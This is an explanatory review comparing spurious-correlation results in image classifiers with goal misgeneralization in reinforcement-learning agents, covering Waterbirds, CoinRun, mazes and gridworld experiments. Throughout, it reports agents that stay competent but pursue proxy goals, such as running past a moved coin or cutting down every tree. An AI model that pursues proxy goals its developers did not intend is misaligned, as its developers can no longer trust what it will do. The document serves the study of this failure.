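# Do minority-fraction findings from supervised learning carry over to goal learning in reinforcement learning?

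## Rare evidence in classification and in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a model is given examples with the right answers and learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, a model, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. In both, the training data may allow an easy rule that gives nearly the same results as the rule the designer intended. A model that learns the easy rule will seem to work until it meets cases where the two rules disagree. Training often includes a few such cases, and researchers have measured how much they help a classifier, a supervised model that sorts inputs into categories. It is less clear whether these findings hold for an agent that learns a goal from reward.

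### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a widely used dataset for testing classifiers, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each image "waterbird" if it shows a seabird or waterfowl, such as a gull, puffin or mallard, and "landbird" otherwise. To make an easy rule available, they placed 95% of the waterbirds in the training images over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in training but does not cause it.

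Label and background together sort the images into four groups. The training set, by the count of Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, because there the background points to the wrong label. The minority fraction is the share of labelled training examples in which this happens:

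$$\frac{184 + 56}{4{,}795} \approx 5.0\%.$$

Standard training adjusts the model until its average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, is as small as possible over the training set. An average forgives rare failures. A classifier that used nothing but the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and would get every image in the minority groups wrong. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group $g$ the model handles worst:

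$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g .$$

Sagawa's team measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Recent runs show a smaller gap. Luo and colleagues report 90.8% on average and 73.2% on the worst group, while Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report 93.6% and 74.9%. All three teams started from the same type of pretrained image network and had the same number of training images in each group, so something other than the minority fraction must explain why the recent worst-group accuracies are some 15 points higher than Sagawa's.

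The model that scored 60.0% had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that works on new ones. Rare images still helped, because worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% when Roder and Schweighofer left out all 240 minority images.

### Learning from reward

An agent has no labels to copy. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and may receive a reward. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and in current systems a neural network computes it. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

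$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Policy gradient methods change the parameters of the policy network, here $w$, in the direction that should raise the expected return. A common estimate of that direction, in the form found in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\right].$$

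$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the steps the agent has taken. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the action taken at step $t$ more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, and it sets the sign and size of the move. The action becomes more probable in that state if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

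To compare a return with what was expected, many methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy network, or actor. The critic estimates the value of a state, which *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) defines as the return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. Suppose the critic estimates a state's value at 6 and the agent goes on to collect 10. Ignoring discounting, the action it took there has an advantage of about 4. If the critic had already predicted 10, the same success would have changed almost nothing.

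Most of the goal-learning experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes its training loop step by step. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of experience. The algorithm then estimates the advantages, updates the policy by making several passes over the batch, and collects a new batch with the updated policy. This is called on-policy sampling because the agent trains only on episodes that its current version has just produced.

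### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the platform game CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A program generates each level, which is one instance of the environment, from a random seed, so the supply is practically endless. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill the character on contact. Only the coin gives reward. The episode ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps, and a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps. Cobbe's team trained one agent on about 2 million different levels over 256 million steps.

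In all those training levels, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) then moved the coin to random accessible places to test whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. The agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

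The coin is the true goal, which the designer rewards. Moving right is a proxy goal, another aim that earns nearly the same reward in training. At test time the agent showed goal misgeneralization, meaning that it stayed competent in a new situation but pursued a proxy goal. An agent that died or got stuck in the new levels would show a failure of capability instead. The reward was not at fault, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The moved coin remains the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a system can acquire goals its developers did not intend.

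Researchers have to infer a proxy goal from behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply to the right. To tell these apart, Langosco's team made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it. Its critic had learned something different, giving the highest values to states just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

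Later work in mazes suggests that agents often do pursue something consistent outside their training conditions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. They gave each object one score per agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs these scores were enough to predict which object the agent would reach first more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the reverse in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature defines the goal seems to depend on the set-up, so predicting it from either experiment alone would be rash.

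### Levels that separate the two goals

"The coin is somewhere else" is a good enough description for one game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a definition that works for any pair of goals. Let $\theta$ be a level and $\Pi$ the set of all policies. Write the true goal as a reward function $R$ and the proxy goal as another reward function $\tilde R$. The expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ if $R$ supplies the rewards and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ if $\tilde R$ does. A level is non-distinguishing when

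$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing, and no amount of training on it will discourage a mouse that takes the best route to the corner.

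For a constant $C \ge 0$, a level is $C$-distinguishing when

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi\in\Pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'\in\Pi} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}.$$

The set on the right contains the policies whose true return comes within $C$ of the best possible. The level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short on the true goal. The full term is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing", because other policies that are best for the proxy goal may not fall that far short. With the cheese to one side, one mouse may run to the corner and stay there, while another runs to the corner and then fetches the cheese. Both are best for the proxy goal, but training in this level penalises the second mouse only for reaching the cheese late.

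With $C = 0$ every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but with a larger $C$ some levels are neither. Suppose the best possible true return in a level is 0.90, and the worst true return among the policies that are best for the proxy goal is 0.85. The level is $0.01$-distinguishing, because the shortfall of 0.05 exceeds 0.01, but it is neither $0.1$-distinguishing nor non-distinguishing.

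The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently. For training, it only matters whether pursuing the proxy goal at the expense of the true one ever lowers the agent's reward in a level, not the reverse. If walls completely enclose the cheese in a maze, for example, every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal for the true goal, so the level counts as non-distinguishing even though the cheese is nowhere near the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a symmetric notion, goal-environment ambiguity, which requires both goals to have exactly the same set of optimal policies. The enclosed-cheese level would fail that test. The one-sided version better describes what the agent can learn from its rewards, because it can't learn anything about cheese from a level where nothing earns reward.

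The quantity $\alpha$ now follows. Let $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ be the distribution from which training draws its levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training distributions made up only of non-distinguishing and $C$-distinguishing levels, and define

$$\alpha = \Pr_{\theta \sim \Lambda^{\text{Train}}}\left[\theta \text{ is } C\text{-distinguishing}\right].$$

A disambiguating episode takes place in a level where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the true goal. The probability that a level is of this kind is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, with $\alpha < \beta$. The worrying case has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1. The designer sets $\alpha$ through the level generator. In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed two generators in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, varying $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. Langosco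 and colleagues had already improved their CoinRun agents by placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels.

Both groups of researchers noticed the similarity to classification. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents to supervised models that use unreliable features, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a proxy goal as a kind of shortcut in the reward function. They also borrow from the work on classifiers the assumption that feedback is correct in the rare cases. The gull in the forest is labeled "waterbird", and the agent still gets a reward for reaching the cheese when it is away from the corner.

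| Classification | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Group: a label combined with a background | Level type: non-distinguishing or distinguishing |
| Minority fraction: share of training examples in which the background points to the wrong label | $\alpha$: share of training levels that are distinguishing |
| Worst-group accuracy | Average return on disambiguating levels |

The two measures in the bottom row are only roughly alike. Worst-group accuracy has a fixed ceiling of 100%, whereas some of the mazes in Abdel Sadek's evaluation have no solution, and the practical ceiling is the return of agents trained with $\alpha = 1$. A low return can also come from incompetence. To rule that out, the team checked that the agents still earned a high return on non-distinguishing levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

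The correspondence may fail in four ways. First, the classifier learns from right answers and the agent from rewards. Second, Waterbirds is a fixed collection, whereas an agent trained with PPO produces its own episodes. Third, a photograph calls for only one answer, but a CoinRun episode calls for dozens or hundreds of actions. Fourth, the unit for counting evidence is less obvious in reinforcement learning. In Waterbirds, 5% means 240 photographs. For one CoinRun agent that encountered 2 million levels, 5% would be 100,000 levels, but one could just as well count episodes or single decisions.

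## What supervised experiments found about minority fractions

Most of what researchers know about minority fractions comes from experiments on image and text classifiers published between 2019 and 2022. Five claims cover the main results, and work since 2025 has confirmed some and narrowed others.

### Claim 1: training on average loss can ignore a rare group

A learner that minimizes average loss can fail to learn a minority group if the group's share of the data is smaller than the error that remains when training ends. If 10 of 1,000 training images belong to the minority, a classifier that gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong is 99% accurate. If training stops once accuracy reaches 98%, it can end before the classifier gets a single minority image right.

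More generally, let $m$ be the minority fraction, and let $e_{\text{maj}}$ and $e_{\text{min}}$ be the error rates on the majority and the minority. The average error is

$$e = (1-m)\,e_{\text{maj}} + m\,e_{\text{min}}.$$

If training reduces $e$ to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it guarantees only that $e_{\text{min}} \le \varepsilon/m$ for the minority. At a tolerance of 2%, this bound is 10% for a 20% minority and 40% for a 5% minority. For a 1% minority it is 200%, which rules out nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have proved a counterpart of this claim for agents.

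The bound only permits neglect, but real networks do neglect rare groups. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after a small number of passes through the data. Average test accuracy was 93.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Even on the training images, accuracy on the worst group was only 7.1%, so the network had not fitted that group at all. They then trained the same type of network with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

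$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. This network, also stopped early, reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group and 93.2% on average. A briefly trained network could therefore handle the rare group, so the poor accuracy on that group came from averaging the loss.

Longer training may end a network's neglect of the minority. In a toy problem in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), the spurious feature was wrong in a share $\nu$ of the examples, and small linear networks stayed stuck at an accuracy of $1-\nu$ for many steps before they improved. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on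 whether the first two values differ, and the third value matches the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. They proved that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third value carried no information. For a constant $\lambda$, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it keeps the spurious feature as well.

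### Claim 2: the first few per cent matter most

Worst-group accuracy rises with the minority fraction, most steeply when the fraction is small. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) generated three versions of Waterbirds and trained a copy of the same pretrained image network on each. They tested all three networks on ordinary images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

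| Minority fraction in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |

On ordinary images, raising the minority fraction from 0% to 5% increased accuracy by 35 percentage points, or about 7 per point of minority fraction. Raising it from 5% to 50% added another 18, or 0.4 per point. Three measurements are too few to show where the gains start to shrink, or whether most of the early gain comes from the first few images.

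Other teams have also found that accuracy rises with the minority fraction, but by different amounts. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), worst-group accuracy rises from 46.4% with no minority images to 64.9% with 5%, a gain of 18.5 points, which is less than half the gain Roder and Schweighofer found. Accuracy at the same fraction varies even more between studies. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 85.5% from ordinary training at the usual 5%, after trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa's early-stopped network scored 6.7% at the same fraction. Within one set-up, a larger fraction helps, but a designer can predict very little about accuracy from the fraction alone.

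The decline occurs even on an easy task. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a linear classifier to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, representing the images so that the digit alone was enough to separate the training set perfectly. They added a spurious feature with two values and reversed its relation to the label at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of training images in which the feature agreed with the label rose from 50% to 100%.

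A more serious qualification is that some subgroups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total number of training examples constant, for many subgroups in four image and text datasets. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source. Commonly suspected factors, such as how rare a subgroup had been in pretraining or how badly the starting model did on it, did not consistently predict which subgroups would benefit. The distance between the pretrained model's internal representations of the subgroups was a better predictor.

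These subgroups differ from the minority groups in Waterbirds because a patient's age need not point to the wrong diagnosis in the way that a forest behind a gull points to the wrong label. The result is therefore weak evidence against claim 2 as it applies to spurious features, but good evidence against the broader belief that any underperforming group needs a larger share of the training data.

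### Claim 3: counts and model size matter as well as fractions

A large network can memorize its few minority examples without learning anything from them that works on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person is blond, gender is the spurious feature, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. They trained networks of increasing width on the same data, weighting the loss so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group's test images wrong. The widest networks fitted every training image but got more than 60% of the worst group's test images wrong, although their average error was lower. With the ordinary, unweighted loss, the worst group did badly at every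 width, so using a small network is not enough by itself.

Their explanation is that large networks tend towards the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. A network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the minority. One that relies on the intended feature has to memorize every example, from any group, where that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. In a simplified linear model they proved bounds on the squared size of the weights each strategy needs:

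$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\text{min}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{intended}}\|^2 \ge c\,n,$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the number of all examples, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ do not depend on either. Suppose the bird itself were too unclear in 10% of the Waterbirds images. The intended rule would then require about 480 memorized images and the background rule only 240.

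This argument depends on the ratio of $n_{\text{min}}$ to $n$. Nagarajan's team changed that ratio without changing the set of distinct examples. They put every image into the training set twice, once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. After the duplication, the trained networks relied more on the spurious feature. The team traces the effect to the start of training, when all examples have similar losses. If a share $p$ of the examples agrees with the spurious feature, the early updates increase that feature's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0 for a balanced set and about 0.82 at ten to one. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the correction is extremely slow.

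The number of training examples from a group affects the group's error separately from its fraction of the data. *Representation Matters* (2021) gives formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a group's error from its own count and the total number of examples. These formulas may not be reliable enough for planning, since Alloula and colleagues found that small changes in the data substantially changed fits of this kind.

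Recent work supports the part about memorization. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found networks that were often perfect on the minority groups in training but consistently poor on them afterwards. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network trained on Waterbirds stores its minority images. Switching off two or three of its channels, the units of an image network, changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in a minority group (22 of the 184 landbirds on water) and by at most 2.15 points in a majority group. Test accuracy hardly changed, as expected if those channels held memorized images. But the network had fitted only 48% of the landbirds on water before any channels were switched off, so it shows partial memorization at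 most.

### Claim 4: rebalancing can stand in for a larger fraction

A designer who can't collect more minority examples can reweight or subsample the existing data. Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Idrissi and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last column shows how the four-dataset average changed when they allowed only weak regularization (no early stopping and only a small penalty on large weights).

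| Method | Waterbirds | Average of four datasets | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 78.4% | −12.0 points |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

Subsampling Waterbirds reduces the number of minority images from 240 to 112 but raises their share from 5% to 50%. Worst-group accuracy still rose, so balance mattered more in this case than the number of minority images. Reweighting is less reliable because a network that already fits every training image has almost no loss left to reweight. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, compared with 25.6% for their best reweighted network.

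Last-layer retraining replaces only the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into a label. The designer trains the network in the ordinary way, then discards that layer and fits a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues used this method to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The grey-background column in the table under claim 2 shows why so little retraining is enough. Even the network trained without any minority images recognized birds well once the background was removed, so it had learned the intended feature, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

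Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last-layer retraining gave no gain over ordinary training when the retraining set had the same group balance as the original training set. Some earlier experiments had suggested that retraining helps even when the new set is as unbalanced as the old one, but the methods that had seemed to work without balanced groups were balancing them implicitly. So last-layer retraining still needs balanced groups, though only in a much smaller dataset.

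Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious features. The method also usually requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, if only to choose between trained models. When Idrissi's team chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for subsampling. Detecting minority examples automatically may reduce the need for labels. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing on automatically flagged examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the detector flagged about twice as many images as it should have. That result comes from a single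 run on one dataset.

### Claim 5: an easier spurious feature calls for a larger fraction

Kirichenko's team also trained networks on "Dominoes", images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart, and served as the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version of the dataset. The top half agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

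At 100%, the networks used only the top half and got 0% accuracy on the worst group in every version. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal features to test whether these still contained information about the bottom half. For the digits and the clothes they did, even with no minority images in training. For the cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty was widest, the information was much poorer at 100% but almost complete at 99%. A 1% minority was therefore unnecessary for learning the intended feature in two versions but made a large difference in the third.

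Earlier work is consistent with this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) summarizes 2020 results by Hermann and Lampinen, who found cases where a network preferred a less reliable feature with a linear relation to the label over a more reliable one with a nonlinear relation. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a language model uses a feature: how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence fine-tuning provides. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar is also consistent, since their spurious feature is a single value and the true rule combines two.

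Claim 5 is still the least precise of the five, because none of these experiments measured how the minority fraction a network needs changes with how easy the spurious feature is. "Easy" can also mean either reliable or simple. In their 2020 simulations, Sagawa's team varied how noisy the spurious feature was compared with the intended one. Large networks did worse than small ones on the minority only when the spurious feature was at least as clear as the intended one and the majority was large. Both features were equally simple, so this result concerns reliability, whereas the Dominoes result concerns complexity.

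### The conditions behind the five claims

The experiments share the three conditions already noted for Waterbirds: a fixed dataset, a correct label for every example and a single decision per example. A fourth shared condition is that the learner cannot change the size of the groups. Idrissi's team trained for up to 360 passes over Waterbirds, so the same 56 images of waterbirds on land could appear hundreds of times, however badly the network classified them. Group DRO shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, but the images stay the same. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network gets new examples at every step, but always from the same distribution.

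Claim 2 depends on almost all the labels being correct. Even Waterbirds contains some mistakes, as Hill and colleagues note. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) covers experiments in which a strong model learned from labels produced by a weaker one. If the weaker model had trained on balanced data, the strong model improved on it more when the images it labelled had a larger minority fraction. If the weaker model itself relied on the spurious feature, the improvement shrank as that fraction rose towards 50%.

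## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization disagree about how much of the work on classifiers applies to agents. Some think an agent that pursues a proxy goal has the same statistical problem as a classifier that relies on the background, so a small share of levels that contradict the proxy should help in the same way. Others argue that an agent's behaviour determines what evidence it gets, so a share set by the designer does not describe what the agent learns from. A third group would use a training method that selects levels where the agent falls short, instead of fixing a share. This grouping is made here for comparison. The researchers have not debated one another in these terms, and some papers support more than one view.

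### The same statistical problem

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, fit classification and reinforcement learning into one framework. In both, training selects a function that maps inputs to outputs. An image classifier maps images to labels, and a reinforcement learning agent maps observations to actions. Misgeneralization is possible when two parameter settings score equally well on the training data but lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Which one training finds depends on chance and on the learner's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends towards when several fit.

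This account applies whether the score comes from labels or rewards, so Shah's team counts some well-known classifier failures as goal misgeneralization. For example, a network trained to tell wolves from huskies learned to detect snow instead, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow.

The best evidence that small shares help agents comes from CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random accessible place instead of at the right-hand end. The share of training levels with a random coin ranged from 0% to 20%. The team's standard set-up was PPO with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. They then measured two kinds of failure:

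- **Failure of capability:** the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The team measured this on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. The team measured this on test levels, where the coin was always in a random place.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the team worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin and used that rate as a baseline for complete failure to learn the goal. Even the agents that had never seen a random coin misgeneralized less often than this baseline. Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had random coins, and larger shares reduced it further.

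The 2022 paper gives the failure rates only as a graph. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), published online, includes an earlier version of the graph. A commenter there, adamShimi, estimated that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels reduced goal misgeneralization by about two thirds, but also noticed that capability failures became more frequent. The commenter suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough before it is competent to do anything better. If so, the fall in goal misgeneralization may overstate the improvement, because an agent that dies before reaching the end of a level does not count as misgeneralizing. The 2022 paper measures capability on the training levels, which would not reveal extra deaths in the random-coin levels.

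A 2% share also amounts to many episodes. At 50 to 500 steps per episode, 200 million steps make up between 400,000 and 4 million episodes, of which 8,000 to 80,000 would have a randomly placed coin. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, although a network sees each of them many times. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Langosco's team tried no share between 0% and 2%, so a smaller one might have worked.

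However, many levels with randomly placed coins still reward the proxy goal of running right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, mostly because the coin lay in its path. If the same holds in training, an agent that runs right would miss the reward in at most 0.8% of episodes, not 2%.

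Conclusions about whether such an agent has learned anything about coins depend on the baseline. Armstrong's team compared it with a simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The program collected 55.50% of the coins, and the team thought the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Armstrong's and Shah's results suggest that the agent learned little or nothing about coins, whereas Langosco's baseline suggests that it learned something.

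Shah's team also replicated the improvement from more varied training, but they varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. They chose its horizontal position at random, in steps of 10% of the level's length, from a range that always included the right-hand end. They used a different training algorithm from Langosco's team and a network with memory. They averaged the results over 10 training runs, testing each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin only at the end typically ignored it when it was in the middle, but those trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

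This result is stronger than Langosco's in one respect. Shah's agents had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level during training, and still went for it there. In Langosco's training levels, the random coins could appear anywhere the test coins could, much as Waterbirds contains some training images from every group. But Shah's result is not evidence that a small share of varied levels is enough. If the coin was equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, it was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

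Slight variation had less effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first placed cheese in the upper right corner, then varied its position within a region around that corner, enlarging the region for each new agent. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

Diversification, a technique from classification, has also worked in CoinRun. It involves training several models that fit the same data in different ways and then choosing between them. Armstrong's team applied this idea to rewards, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right, then recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of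 the level. After a person picked the coin reward, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps and collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. These results fit the view that the problem is the same as in classification, although they come from a single test on a single game.

### The agent produces its own evidence

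In both Waterbirds and CoinRun, researchers deliberately built the misleading correlation into the training data. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe correlations that agents create themselves. They imagine an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee from one room and copies from another. The route to the coffee machine through the printer room is longer than the direct corridor, so the robot normally enters the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but makes a copy and returns with that instead.

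The printer room became a sign that someone wanted copies because of the routes the robot chose, not because of the building or the mix of orders. Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding. Suppose that half of the training orders were for coffee. Early on, while the robot still wandered, it would sometimes have passed through the printer room on its way to the coffee machine. These episodes would have become rarer as its routes improved, even though half of the orders were still for coffee.

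The designer's share stays constant in this example, but the encounter rate falls. The encounter rate is the share of training episodes in which the agent reaches the point where the two goals require different actions. On-policy sampling makes the problem worse because the agent no longer trains on its earlier, more varied episodes. Langosco and colleagues make the related point that generalization to new conditions is especially important when an agent learns online, because each policy update shifts the training distribution.

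Two of Shah's experiments show how much an agent's behaviour can change its evidence. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that hits a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, and trained agents have often destroyed them all soon afterwards. Agents trained on 25-step episodes therefore rarely experienced a world without monsters, and in 200-step episodes they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The share of monster-free situations in training depended on the length of the episodes and how well the agent fought, not on a choice by the designers.

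Tree Gridworld has no separate episodes at all. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With $n$ trees left out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new tree is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

In the tree-chopping experiment by Shah's team, the chance of a tree regrowing is about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it improved, it cut down every tree in most of its 256 copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the team set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered. The training data contained little evidence against chopping as fast as possible until the agent became skilled, when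 the evidence became overwhelming, so no single fraction describes the data.

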